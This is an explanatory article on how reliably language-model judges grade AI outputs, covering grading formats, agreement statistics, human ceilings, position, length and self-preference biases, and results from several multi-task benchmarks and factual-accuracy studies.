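# Which properties of AI behaviour a model judge can assess reliably, and which still need humans

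## What a model judge is and how its reliability is measured

A model judge is a language model that grades the output or conduct of another AI system. To check whether a chatbot answers accurately, for example, someone can give the judge a question, the chatbot's answer and an instruction such as "rate the accuracy of this answer from 1 to 10". The judge returns a number, usually with a few sentences of reasons. Researchers mostly call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of the practice, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the main judge.

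Model judges became widely used because human grading is slow and expensive, and older automatic measures are often inadequate. BLEU and ROUGE, for example, count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, which is a poor guide to quality when a question has many good answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes how judges now label data and supply feedback during training, as well as grading finished systems, so their mistakes can affect the behaviour of later models as well as published scores.

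### Four grading formats

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where a judge J takes n candidate outputs and returns a result R, which may be a score, a ranking or a choice.

In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one candidate at a time. For example, it reads a reply to a customer who wants a refund and gives it 7 out of 10 for helpfulness. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two candidates, such as two summaries of the same news article, and returns "A", "B" or "tie". Zheng and colleagues point out that both methods have drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 6 chatbots make 15 pairs per question and 60 make 1,770. Pointwise scoring avoids this growth, but it can miss fine differences, and its scores may shift when someone replaces the judge model.

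In reference-based grading, the judge also receives a known correct answer. For example, if the question asks for the boiling point of ethanol and the reference answer is 78 °C, the judge decides whether "about 173 °F" matches it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this format for factual tasks where the judge may not know the answer. A reference can help even when the judge could work out the answer itself, because a wrong solution in the prompt can mislead it. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade wrong solutions to ten mathematics questions, with the answers in both orders, and it passed a wrong solution in 14 of 20 trials. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and then put that solution in the prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3.

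Rubric grading breaks the verdict into a list of criteria. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) paired short science answers with checklists of ten claims each, and the judge returned a yes or no for every claim. An answer on why the seasons change might get a yes for "mentions the tilt of the Earth's axis" and a no for "explains why the hemispheres have opposite seasons". A judge can also combine formats, for example by comparing two answers against a rubric with a reference answer in view.

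### Consistent, in agreement, or correct

People who call a model judge reliable may mean that its verdicts are consistent, that they match human verdicts, or that they are correct. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Self-agreement is the easiest to test, since it needs no human labels. The simplest method is to run the judge twice on the same items. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) instead vary the judge's instructions with typing errors, line breaks or synonyms that preserve the meaning, and check whether the scores change. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) swap the order of two answers and count how often the judge's preference changes. They also look for circular preferences, where the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and count the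 fewest verdicts that would have to change to make the ranking consistent.

To measure how well a model judge agrees with people, researchers need items that people have labelled. Measuring whether it is correct requires the truth or something close to it, such as an answer key, an error they planted, or careful adjudication by experts.

Measurement theory, the branch of social science that studies how scores relate to concepts, distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability, in the narrow statistical sense, means that repeated or equivalent judgments give the same result, and validity means that a judgment measures the property it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues link random error to lower reliability and systematic error to lower validity. Averaging over many runs reduces random error but not systematic error.

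A judge can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. For example, a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first will give the same verdicts every time it is run on the same pairs, regardless of what the answers contain. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found a milder version of this problem in two of the sixteen judges it tested for both repeatability and order effects. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon, whose company sells AI-assisted marking to schools, give the example of an essay judge that measures only length. Its scores are highly reproducible but are no guide to the quality of the writing.

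Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the judged property alone and change it when an edit changes that property. Most earlier tests of judges covered only the first condition. To test both, Chen and colleagues made small edits to scientific claims. Some edits only reordered or reformatted the sentence, while others made it claim more, for instance by deleting a "may" or extending a finding from one setting to another. Three human annotators decided whether each edited claim went further than its evidence allowed. Seven judges, compared at a common level of stability, kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that changed the claim, and on only 21% of those that removed a hedge. Rerunning the judges on the same claims would not have exposed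 this problem. The results cover only overclaiming, and the edits were deliberately tiny, so a judge that missed most of them might still tell a careful paper from a reckless one.

A second judge may not expose a faulty question either. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents whose judge was told to flag any statement incompatible with the facts. The study was meant to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but the judge also counted an agent as hallucinating when it merely reported a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error when scored in the same way, because the fault lay in the question.

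Statistics meant to measure a judge's reliability without labels can also mislead, because they can depend on how much the answers vary in quality. Zhu computed KR-20, a standard coefficient of internal consistency, and got 0.522 for a judge that erred on 4.72% of checklist items and 0.523 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. In a simulation with a fixed judge error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Choi and colleagues treat a value below 0.7 on a different reliability coefficient as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that this coefficient also depends on how much the samples vary.

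Three systematic errors come up often enough to have names.

- **Position bias** is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it stands in the prompt. Swapping the order reveals it.
- **Length bias**, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content earns. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by taking answers that contained a list and adding a reworded copy of the same list, which made them longer without adding any information.
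- **Self-preference** is a tendency to favour text that the judge model itself produced. It is harder to isolate, because a strong model's answers may really be better, and rewriting them in another style without changing their quality is difficult.

How large these biases are in current judges is a matter for the studies that measure many judges side by side.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of items on which the judge and a human give the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose people label 50 of 1,000 chatbot responses as harmful and the rest as safe. A judge that labels every response as safe would have 95% agreement with them, even though it detected none of the harmful responses.

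Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters used each label as often as they do now but assigned labels without regard to the items. The people label 95% of responses safe and the judge labels 100% safe. Under that assumption, both would choose "safe" with probability 0.95 × 1.00 = 0.95 and "harmful" with probability 0.05 × 0 = 0, so pₑ = 0.95. Since pₒ is also 0.95, kappa is 0 / 0.05 = 0.

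Another judge might flag 40 of the 50 harmful responses and wrongly flag 50 of the 950 safe ones. Its exact agreement would be 94%, lower than that of the judge that calls everything safe, but its kappa would be 0.54.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how much of the set is harmful. It would change if the same judge, with the same error rates, graded a set that was half harmful.

| Judge | Share of harmful responses | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Balanced accuracy |
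|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything safe | 5% | 95% | 0 | 50% |
| Flags 80% of harmful responses and 5.3% of safe ones | 5% | 94% | 0.54 | 87% |
| Flags 80% of harmful responses and 5.3% of safe ones | 50% | 87% | 0.75 | 87% |

The judge is no better in the last row than in the one above it, yet kappa has risen by a fifth of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Kappas from data sets with different mixes of labels are therefore not directly comparable. For a skewed data set, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) adds a version of kappa that adjusts for how common each label is. With two labels, that version equals 2pₒ − 1, so it would give 0.90 to the judge that calls everything safe, even though kappa was meant to stop such a judge from scoring well.

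Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful responses that a judge flags and the share of safe responses that it clears. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing judges because it does not change with the proportion of harmful responses. The paper also shows how a judge's errors can shrink the measured difference between chatbots. If one chatbot produces harmful responses 10 percentage points more often than another, a judge that flags 80% of harmful responses and 5.3% of safe ones will report a gap of about 7.5 points, because the true gap is multiplied by the difference between those two rates. Statistical corrections exist, but they need human labels. Balanced accuracy also does not show which kind of error is more common. Zhu's judge approved 10.4% of the checklist claims that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those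 that were present, so nearly all its mistakes are false passes, which matters to anyone using it to decide which answers pass.

Krippendorff's alpha extends chance correction to any number of raters and to ordered scales, where scores of 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. Rank correlations such as Spearman's and Kendall's measure whether the judge and the human raters put items in the same order. They cannot detect a judge that scores everything one point too high, and they work badly on short scales, where many items tie.

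### The human ceiling

An agreement score means little without the human ceiling, which is how often qualified people agree with one another on the same items. Zheng and colleagues asked people, mostly graduate students, which of two chatbot answers was better. With ties left out, two people agreed 81% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 63% and 66%, so GPT-4's score was far from perfect but slightly higher than the rate between people.

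A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two people each label yes-or-no items correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A judge that never errs agrees with each of them 80% of the time, 12 points more than they agree with each other. But anyone who treats one person's labels as the truth will conclude that the judge gets a fifth of the items wrong.

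Results like this are common. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a large collection of web documents, six people sorted documents into categories, and each agreed more with two strong language models than with the other people. This is consistent with the models being more accurate than the human labellers, but does not prove it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that models generally agree more closely with the majority of three human coders than with individual coders, and cautions that a majority can overrule a defensible minority reading.

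*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that overall agreement can make a model judge look more reliable than it is. The study used sentence pairs for which five people had each decided whether one sentence follows from the other. Overall, the people agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.70, and a 2024 model, Claude 3 Sonnet, agreed with their majority at 0.72. The researchers then split the items by how far the people had agreed. On the most contested items, the model's agreement with the majority was 0.37, while the people's agreement with one another was 0.04. It is easy to exceed human agreement on such items, because when two people disagree, even a random label will often match one of them. On the items where all five people agreed, the model reached only 0.83. Human agreement on those items is perfect by construction, so the gap is partly an artefact of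 the split. Still, the model differed from the people on 11% of those pairs, and noisy human labels are unlikely to explain that.

Examining the cases where a model judge and people disagree helps show whether the judge is better than people or just lucky. Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's verdict whenever it differed from their own. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%, although a fluent explanation may persuade people whether or not it is right. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that most of the large disagreements in their essay marking came from people pressing the wrong button or struggling to read bad handwriting. Asking a second model to settle disagreements provides weaker evidence than it seems to, because models can make the same mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test built on riddles from many cultures, two judges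 came close to human levels of agreement but shared about two-thirds of their errors.

### Facts and reactions

The value of a human label also depends on the kind of property. Some properties do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a summary contradicts its source or whether a program returns the right total. For these properties, human labels are evidence of the right answer, but they can be wrong. If an expert and a model judge disagree about a sum, working it out may show that the judge is right.

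Other properties are a matter of how people react, such as whether a joke is funny or a message of condolence comes across as warm. People's labels are then part of what is being measured, so a judge that rates a joke as very funny when hardly anyone laughs is wrong. Elangovan and colleagues draw a similar line between asking how readable a text is, where answers properly vary from person to person, and asking whether one sentence follows from another, where variation more often indicates a mistake or an ambiguity.

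If 60% of readers find a reply condescending, the label "condescending" records only the majority view, so a judge that predicts the 60/40 split provides more information than one that predicts the label. Some disagreement is uninformative, because raters also lose concentration or misread instructions. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, try to separate such mistakes from real differences of interpretation, partly by letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable instead of forcing them to choose one.

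A judge's measured reliability also depends on whose reactions it has to predict. A judge may predict how American graduate students will take a message and fail on elderly patients in Lagos, so two tests of the same judge can give different results and both be accurate. A test of warmth therefore needs a specified group of readers before its score means anything, whereas arithmetic can be tested against an answer key. Many familiar criteria combine a factual question with one about readers' reactions. Helpfulness, for example, depends both on whether the advice in a reply works and on whether the person who asked for it welcomes it.

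## What studies of many properties at once have found

Most studies of model judges test one property, each with its own models and prompts. If one study finds good agreement on factual accuracy and another finds poor agreement on safety, the difference may come from the property or from the judge. A few studies avoid this problem by giving the same judges many tasks in the same way.

### JUDGE-BENCH

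In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) built JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already labelled. They had 11 models label the items again, using the raters' original instructions where available. They measured agreement between models and people with Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's rank correlation for graded scores. Where several people had labelled each item, they also estimated a human ceiling by comparing single raters with the combined labels of all raters.

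The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best judges in the study, show how much depended on the task.

| What the judge assessed | Measure | GPT-4o | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers follows an instruction | kappa | 0.84 | not available |
| The same, with bad answers designed to fool a judge | kappa | 0.58 | not available |
| Whether a summary agrees with its article | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
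| Whether a piece of logical reasoning is sound | kappa | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Risk in medical questions and answers | kappa | 0.01 | not available |
| Safety of chatbot replies (DICES-990) | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Quality of generated recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of replies in a conversation (Topical Chat) | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o and the open model Llama 3.1 70B had the same average kappa, 0.28, but GPT-4o's kappa ranged from −0.24 to 0.84 across tasks. Scores therefore varied much more between tasks than between the leading models.

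On the medical safety data, models often gave advice or an explanation instead of a label, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced every unusable reply with a random label. Only 35% of GPT-4o's replies were usable on average, so most of its recorded verdicts were random. That alone would reduce a kappa of 0.6 to about 0.2. But the random labels do not fully explain the low safety scores, because Llama 3.1 70B gave usable replies 96% of the time and still scored −0.03.

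On DICES, a set of conversations that many people had rated for safety, nearly all replies were usable. The negative kappa means GPT-4o agreed with the raters less often than chance would predict. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute this to the answer options, which included "unsure", because the models tended to choose "unsafe" or "unsure" rather than "safe". The ceiling of 0.27 shows that the raters also disagreed a good deal with each other.

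All the models did poorly at judging how engaging a conversational reply was. This evidence is limited, since it comes from two sets of 60 items. In one set, the human raters had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.08, so there was little agreement for a judge to match.

JUDGE-BENCH also found that models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also detect, though they call this speculative. The two groups also mostly rated different things, which may be a simpler explanation. For example, professional translators graded translations, while non-experts graded news summaries and the plausibility of replies in a conversation.

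*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), a later study, allows a fairer comparison because it tested three open models on SummEval, a dataset in which experts and crowdworkers rated the same machine-written summaries. The models agreed somewhat more with the experts than with the crowdworkers, the opposite of the JUDGE-BENCH result.

SummEval has ratings of several properties for each summary, so agreement can be compared across properties on the same texts. The models' highest agreement with experts was an alpha of 0.726, on whether the summary was factually consistent with the article. On fluency, agreement was much lower and sometimes negative. The experts agreed with one another at 0.588 on fluency, so the summaries differed in ways that people could recognise and the models missed.

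### Preferences and correctness

Norman and colleagues ran a larger comparison in March and April 2026, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks:

- **MT-Bench** has 2,391 comparisons in which people chose the chatbot answer they preferred.
- **JudgeBench**, which is unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH despite its name, has 350 pairs of answers with labels for objective correctness.
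- **RewardBench** has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response to an instruction.

The table gives Cohen's kappa for six of the judges and the range for all 21.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
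| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Range of all 21 judges | 0.376–0.511 | 0.271–0.875 | 0.616–0.898 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the kappa of OpenAI's models nearly doubled on correctness but barely changed on preferences. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and second from last on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is small, so differences of a few hundredths there mean little, but the 0.6 range across judges is far too wide to be noise. On MT-Bench, judges next to each other in the ranking differ by 0.006 on average, so the order in the middle is close to arbitrary.

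The MT-Bench scores are flat partly because people do not agree much about these answers. Zheng and colleagues measured 63% agreement between people, which is a kappa of about 0.45 given three possible verdicts and a chance level of one third. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated an alpha of 0.478 between people on 761 of the MT-Bench comparisons. The 21 judges therefore agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. If a judge became better at noticing mistakes, its agreement with people could rise only a little, and could even fall if the human raters had missed those mistakes.

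JudgeBench leaves more room for improvement. A model that can solve the problem can also tell which answer is right, so progress in mathematics or coding can carry over to judging. Stronger judges also score higher on RewardBench, with the top scores clustered just below 0.9, which suggests that their advantage is not limited to judging correctness. Judges could not score this high if the labels were very noisy. These results fit a broader explanation, that stronger models judge better wherever the labels are consistent enough to show the difference.

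Newer models may therefore be better at predicting what people like, even though their scores on MT-Bench are flat. Testing this would require labels from many more people per comparison, so that the judge could predict the share who prefer each answer. The study also used a single prompt and switched off or limited the models' extended reasoning where it could, which may have lowered some models' scores on the harder correctness questions.

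### Does exact agreement exaggerate by 40 points?

Norman and colleagues also report that, on MT-Bench, exact agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. They call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to agreement by chance. In their example, a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48.

Correcting for chance cannot produce a gap that large here. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, and 85% agreement gives

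κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

With three equally common labels, chance agreement falls to one third and kappa rises to 0.775. For kappa to be 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 71%, as it would be if, for example, the judge and the people each chose the more common of two labels 83% of the time. But Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced, and balanced labels lower chance agreement.

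Ties are a better explanation, because the exact-agreement figure leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie. The paper does not say that kappa leaves them out too, and judging by the figures, it probably does not. In Zheng and colleagues' study, counting ties lowered GPT-4's agreement with people from 85% to 66%. Putting 66% into the kappa formula, with chance agreement at one third, gives 0.49, almost exactly the value in Norman and colleagues' example. So about 19 points of the drop from 85 to 49 come from counting ties, and about 17 come from correcting for chance.

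The other two benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench, support this reading. With two balanced labels, kappa equals twice the exact agreement, minus 1. Most of the JudgeBench kappas and all the RewardBench ones are within 0.05 of that value, so neither benchmark has a large unexplained gap between exact agreement and kappa.

A kappa of 0.48 fairly describes moderate agreement on MT-Bench, and 85% on its own makes the agreement look too high. The gap between percentage agreement and kappa is about the same size when two people are compared, so it is not a weakness specific to model judges.

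### Position, length and self-preference

Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench by showing judges each pair of answers in both orders and measuring how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, with a median of 4.5. Larger and newer models usually did better, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points, compared with 4.5 for the older GPT-4o.

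A judge's average position bias can hide a lot of inconsistency, because a judge that favours whichever answer comes first on some pairs and whichever comes second on others will look unbiased overall. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 2 points, yet its verdict depended on the order of the answers in 18% of pairs. Across 17 judges, the average rate of these reversals rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. For GPT-4o-mini it rose from 13% to 38%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from about 4% to 2%.

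Length bias appears to have shrunk, although the evidence is weaker. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues' padded lists fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 in 21 of 23 cases and GPT-4 in 2. In 2026, Norman and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and found less than 0.011 for all 21 judges. This correlation does not separate length from quality. If the weaker answers in the set tended to be longer, for example, a judge's preference for length could offset its preference for quality and leave a correlation near zero. Padding an answer without adding information is a more direct test, but Norman and colleagues did not repeat it.

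On self-preference, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate about 25% higher, but they could not say whether this was bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used other models as referees to separate an answer's quality from the judge's bias towards it. It found that the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of the judge's training both affect the bias.

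In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to compare only answers of equal quality. They had 20 models answer the same 100 prompts, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to a prompt counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, and a choice counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often the same model chose a designated answer when both came from other models.

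LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, showed the strongest self-preference. It chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias and chose its own answer in only 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three showed no clear bias.

The study's data show no clear relationship between capability and bias. Of the 13 models that could reliably recognise a much better answer, six favoured themselves, four marked themselves down and three were close to neutral. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) nevertheless reported the study as showing that greater capability often came with more bias, and did not mention the nine models that marked themselves down. The article attributes self-preference to familiarity, meaning that a model scores its own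 writing well because it assigns that writing a high probability. Familiarity may contribute, but it cannot be the main influence on models that prefer other models' answers.

The method has two weaknesses. It relies on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide which answers are equal in quality, so if both underrate LongCat's answers, some of LongCat's apparent bias is accurate judgment. Three human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal classification 80% of the time on cases deliberately chosen to be close. The baseline also does not correct for a judge preferring the style it writes in. A judge that scores bulleted lists highly and writes them itself will seem to favour its own work, even if it would score the same list just as highly from another model.

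Yang and colleagues had the judge choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average across the four models they tried. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first did not reliably help, and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

### Repeated runs and grading scales

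Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a judge can give different verdicts on the same item. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times each with identical prompts and measured the agreement between runs. Agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3 on whether a summary was factually consistent, and from 0.27 to 0.56 on MT-Bench. Even Qwen 3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. Stability also varied by property. On SummEval, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were fairly stable when they rated coherence and factual consistency, but very unstable on fluency.

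Norman and colleagues set the randomness to its minimum and found much more stable verdicts, with an average alpha of 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. The two studies used mostly different models, so the setting may not explain the whole difference.

Turning off a judge's randomness lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, no more than the normal variation between runs, although they warn that it makes judges less accurate. Taking the majority verdict of three runs had a clearer benefit, raising balanced accuracy on factual consistency by 1.2 to 2.5 points at three times the cost.

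Agreement between human and model scores also varies with the grading scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six models to score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores match exactly and falls when they differ in order or level. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

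These differences are much smaller than the differences between tasks. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for how similar two sentences are, 0.891 for moral choices and 0.862 for toxicity, but only 0.582 for the quality of summaries, 0.565 for truthfulness and 0.517 for MT-Bench answers. The best scale also varied by task: 0–10 was best on MT-Bench and 0–100 on sentence similarity. But 25 items per task are too few to justify choosing a different scale for each task.

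The high figure for toxicity contrasts with the poor safety results in JUDGE-BENCH. Recognising a hateful statement about a group of people is a different task from deciding whether a chatbot's reply is safe in context, even though both could be classed as "harmfulness".

The intraclass correlation for MT-Bench is low partly because the answers were so similar in quality. When most answers deserve nearly the same score, even small errors can change their order and lower the correlation. The average human and model scores differed by only 8.5% of the scale, less than the 13% for toxicity.

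People distinguished these answers more consistently than the models did, so similarity is not the whole explanation. On MT-Bench, Li and colleagues report a reliability of 0.899 for the average of the 12 people and 0.632 for the average of the six models. Averaging over more raters raises reliability, so the fair comparison is between single raters. The same results imply a reliability of about 0.43 for one person and 0.22 for one model. One of the six models was Mistral 7B, which is small and fairly old and may have lowered the models' figure.

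## Factual accuracy

In the comparisons across tasks, GPT-4o came close to the human ceiling when judging whether a summary agreed with its article, but truthfulness had some of the lowest agreement in the grading-scale study. Both tasks could be called "factual accuracy", which covers at least three questions: whether an answer matches a reference answer, whether a supplied source supports it, and whether it is true.

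An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Suppose someone asks a chatbot in April 2025 how many known moons Saturn has. The answer key, from 2023, gives 146, and the chatbot's search returns a 2020 encyclopedia page that gives 82. In March 2025 astronomers announced 128 more moons, bringing the total to 274. An answer of 146 matches the key but contradicts the page and is false. An answer of 82 matches the page but contradicts the key and is also false. The true answer, 274, contradicts both the key and the page.

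Judges do best at matching a reference answer, since comparing two short texts takes little knowledge of the subject.

### Matching a reference answer

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, used a reference-based grader that works in three steps:

1. The judge reads the question, a system's answer and the reference answer. It returns 4 for a full match, 2 for a partial match and 0 for no match.
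2. A second prompt shows the judge the same texts in a different order, to reduce position bias, and the judge scores them again.
3. A program divides each score by 4 and averages the two.

If one prompt returns 2 and the other returns 4, for example, the final score is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75.

The researchers tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers to questions about encyclopedia articles, technical support and company documents. Three annotators scored each answer against the same reference. Pairs of annotators had an average kappa of 0.801. The best judge, the open model Mixtral 8x22B, averaged 0.813 with the annotators. Half of the judges met the study's standard for human-level agreement.

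Newer models had no advantage here. GPT-4o scored 0.728 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 0.720, while Llama 3 70B, from 2024, reached 0.811. In contrast, newer models are far ahead on JudgeBench, where judges have to work out the right answer themselves. Some ability is still necessary, since the very small Llama 3.2 1B scored only 0.005. Han and colleagues call four judges "super-consistent" for agreeing with people unusually often, but the best of them was only 0.012 above the human figure, which comes from just three pairs of annotators.

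*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler grader for questions about long records of what AI agents had done. The judge, Qwen3 32B, receives the question, the reference answer and the answer to be graded. It is told to consider correctness, completeness and relevance, and to reply only "yes" or "no". People labelled 300 of the answers, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs on 92.67%. The judge passed 7 of the 95 wrong answers and rejected 15 of the 205 right ones, so both error rates are about 7%, and kappa works out at 0.83.

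These errors partly cancel out in a benchmark score. The judge passed 65.7% of the answers and people passed 68.3%, a difference of 2.6 points. Someone who relies on the verdict for a single answer faces the full 7% error rate.

A model judge's agreement with humans varies with the kind of answer. For short factual answers, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that a judge with a reference agreed with a human annotator 98% to 100% of the time. On open questions about computer architecture, the judge in *QuArch* (2025) matched the experts' consensus on 89.4% of answers, and the experts agreed with one another on 90.9%. The gap was wider in *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. The two human reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82, while the judge's kappa was 0.69 with one and 0.64 with the other.

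Most of the judge's errors in *BLUEX v2* were false passes. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions based on statutes, the judge wrongly passed only 0.9% of answers but wrongly failed 10.8%, partly because it rejected correct answers that were less specific than the reference.

Whoever writes the grading instructions decides how much an answer may leave out, and that decision can greatly change the results. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) had a person and several model judges sort 330 answers into "correct", "incomplete" and "incorrect". Under a lenient count that accepted "incomplete" as well as "correct", Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the person on 277 answers and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 280. Under a strict count, Claude agreed on 227 and Llama on 179.

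### When the judge does not know the answer

Without a reference answer, a judge has to rely on its own knowledge and reasoning. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues measured how much this matters in *No Free Labels* (2025). Financial professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all of them, human annotators marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, and five of the models then served as judges. Each judge had also answered the questions itself, so the researchers could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.

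The table shows the kappa between judges and annotators when the judge graded one answer at a time.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
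| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

When judges graded answers to questions they had got wrong themselves, they did little better than chance unless they had an expert reference. Even the small Qwen model graded better with a reference than GPT-4o did without one. Comparisons are safest within a row, because the rows differ in their mix of correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o's figures for the questions it got wrong are uncertain by about 0.14 either way, far too little to explain the rise from 0.16 to 0.81.

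Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 graded mathematics much better after solving the problem itself. Results from Krumdick and colleagues suggest that this helps only when the solution is right. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to questions it had got wrong, adding its own answer as a reference lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16.

A model can write the reference, but a person has to check it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answer and 0.69 with an expert's. It fell to 0.21 with a reference that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

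All these judges are from 2024 or earlier. Newer models can answer more questions, so they should have this problem less often, but it will remain for questions at the edge of their knowledge. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, report a similar weakness across three languages.

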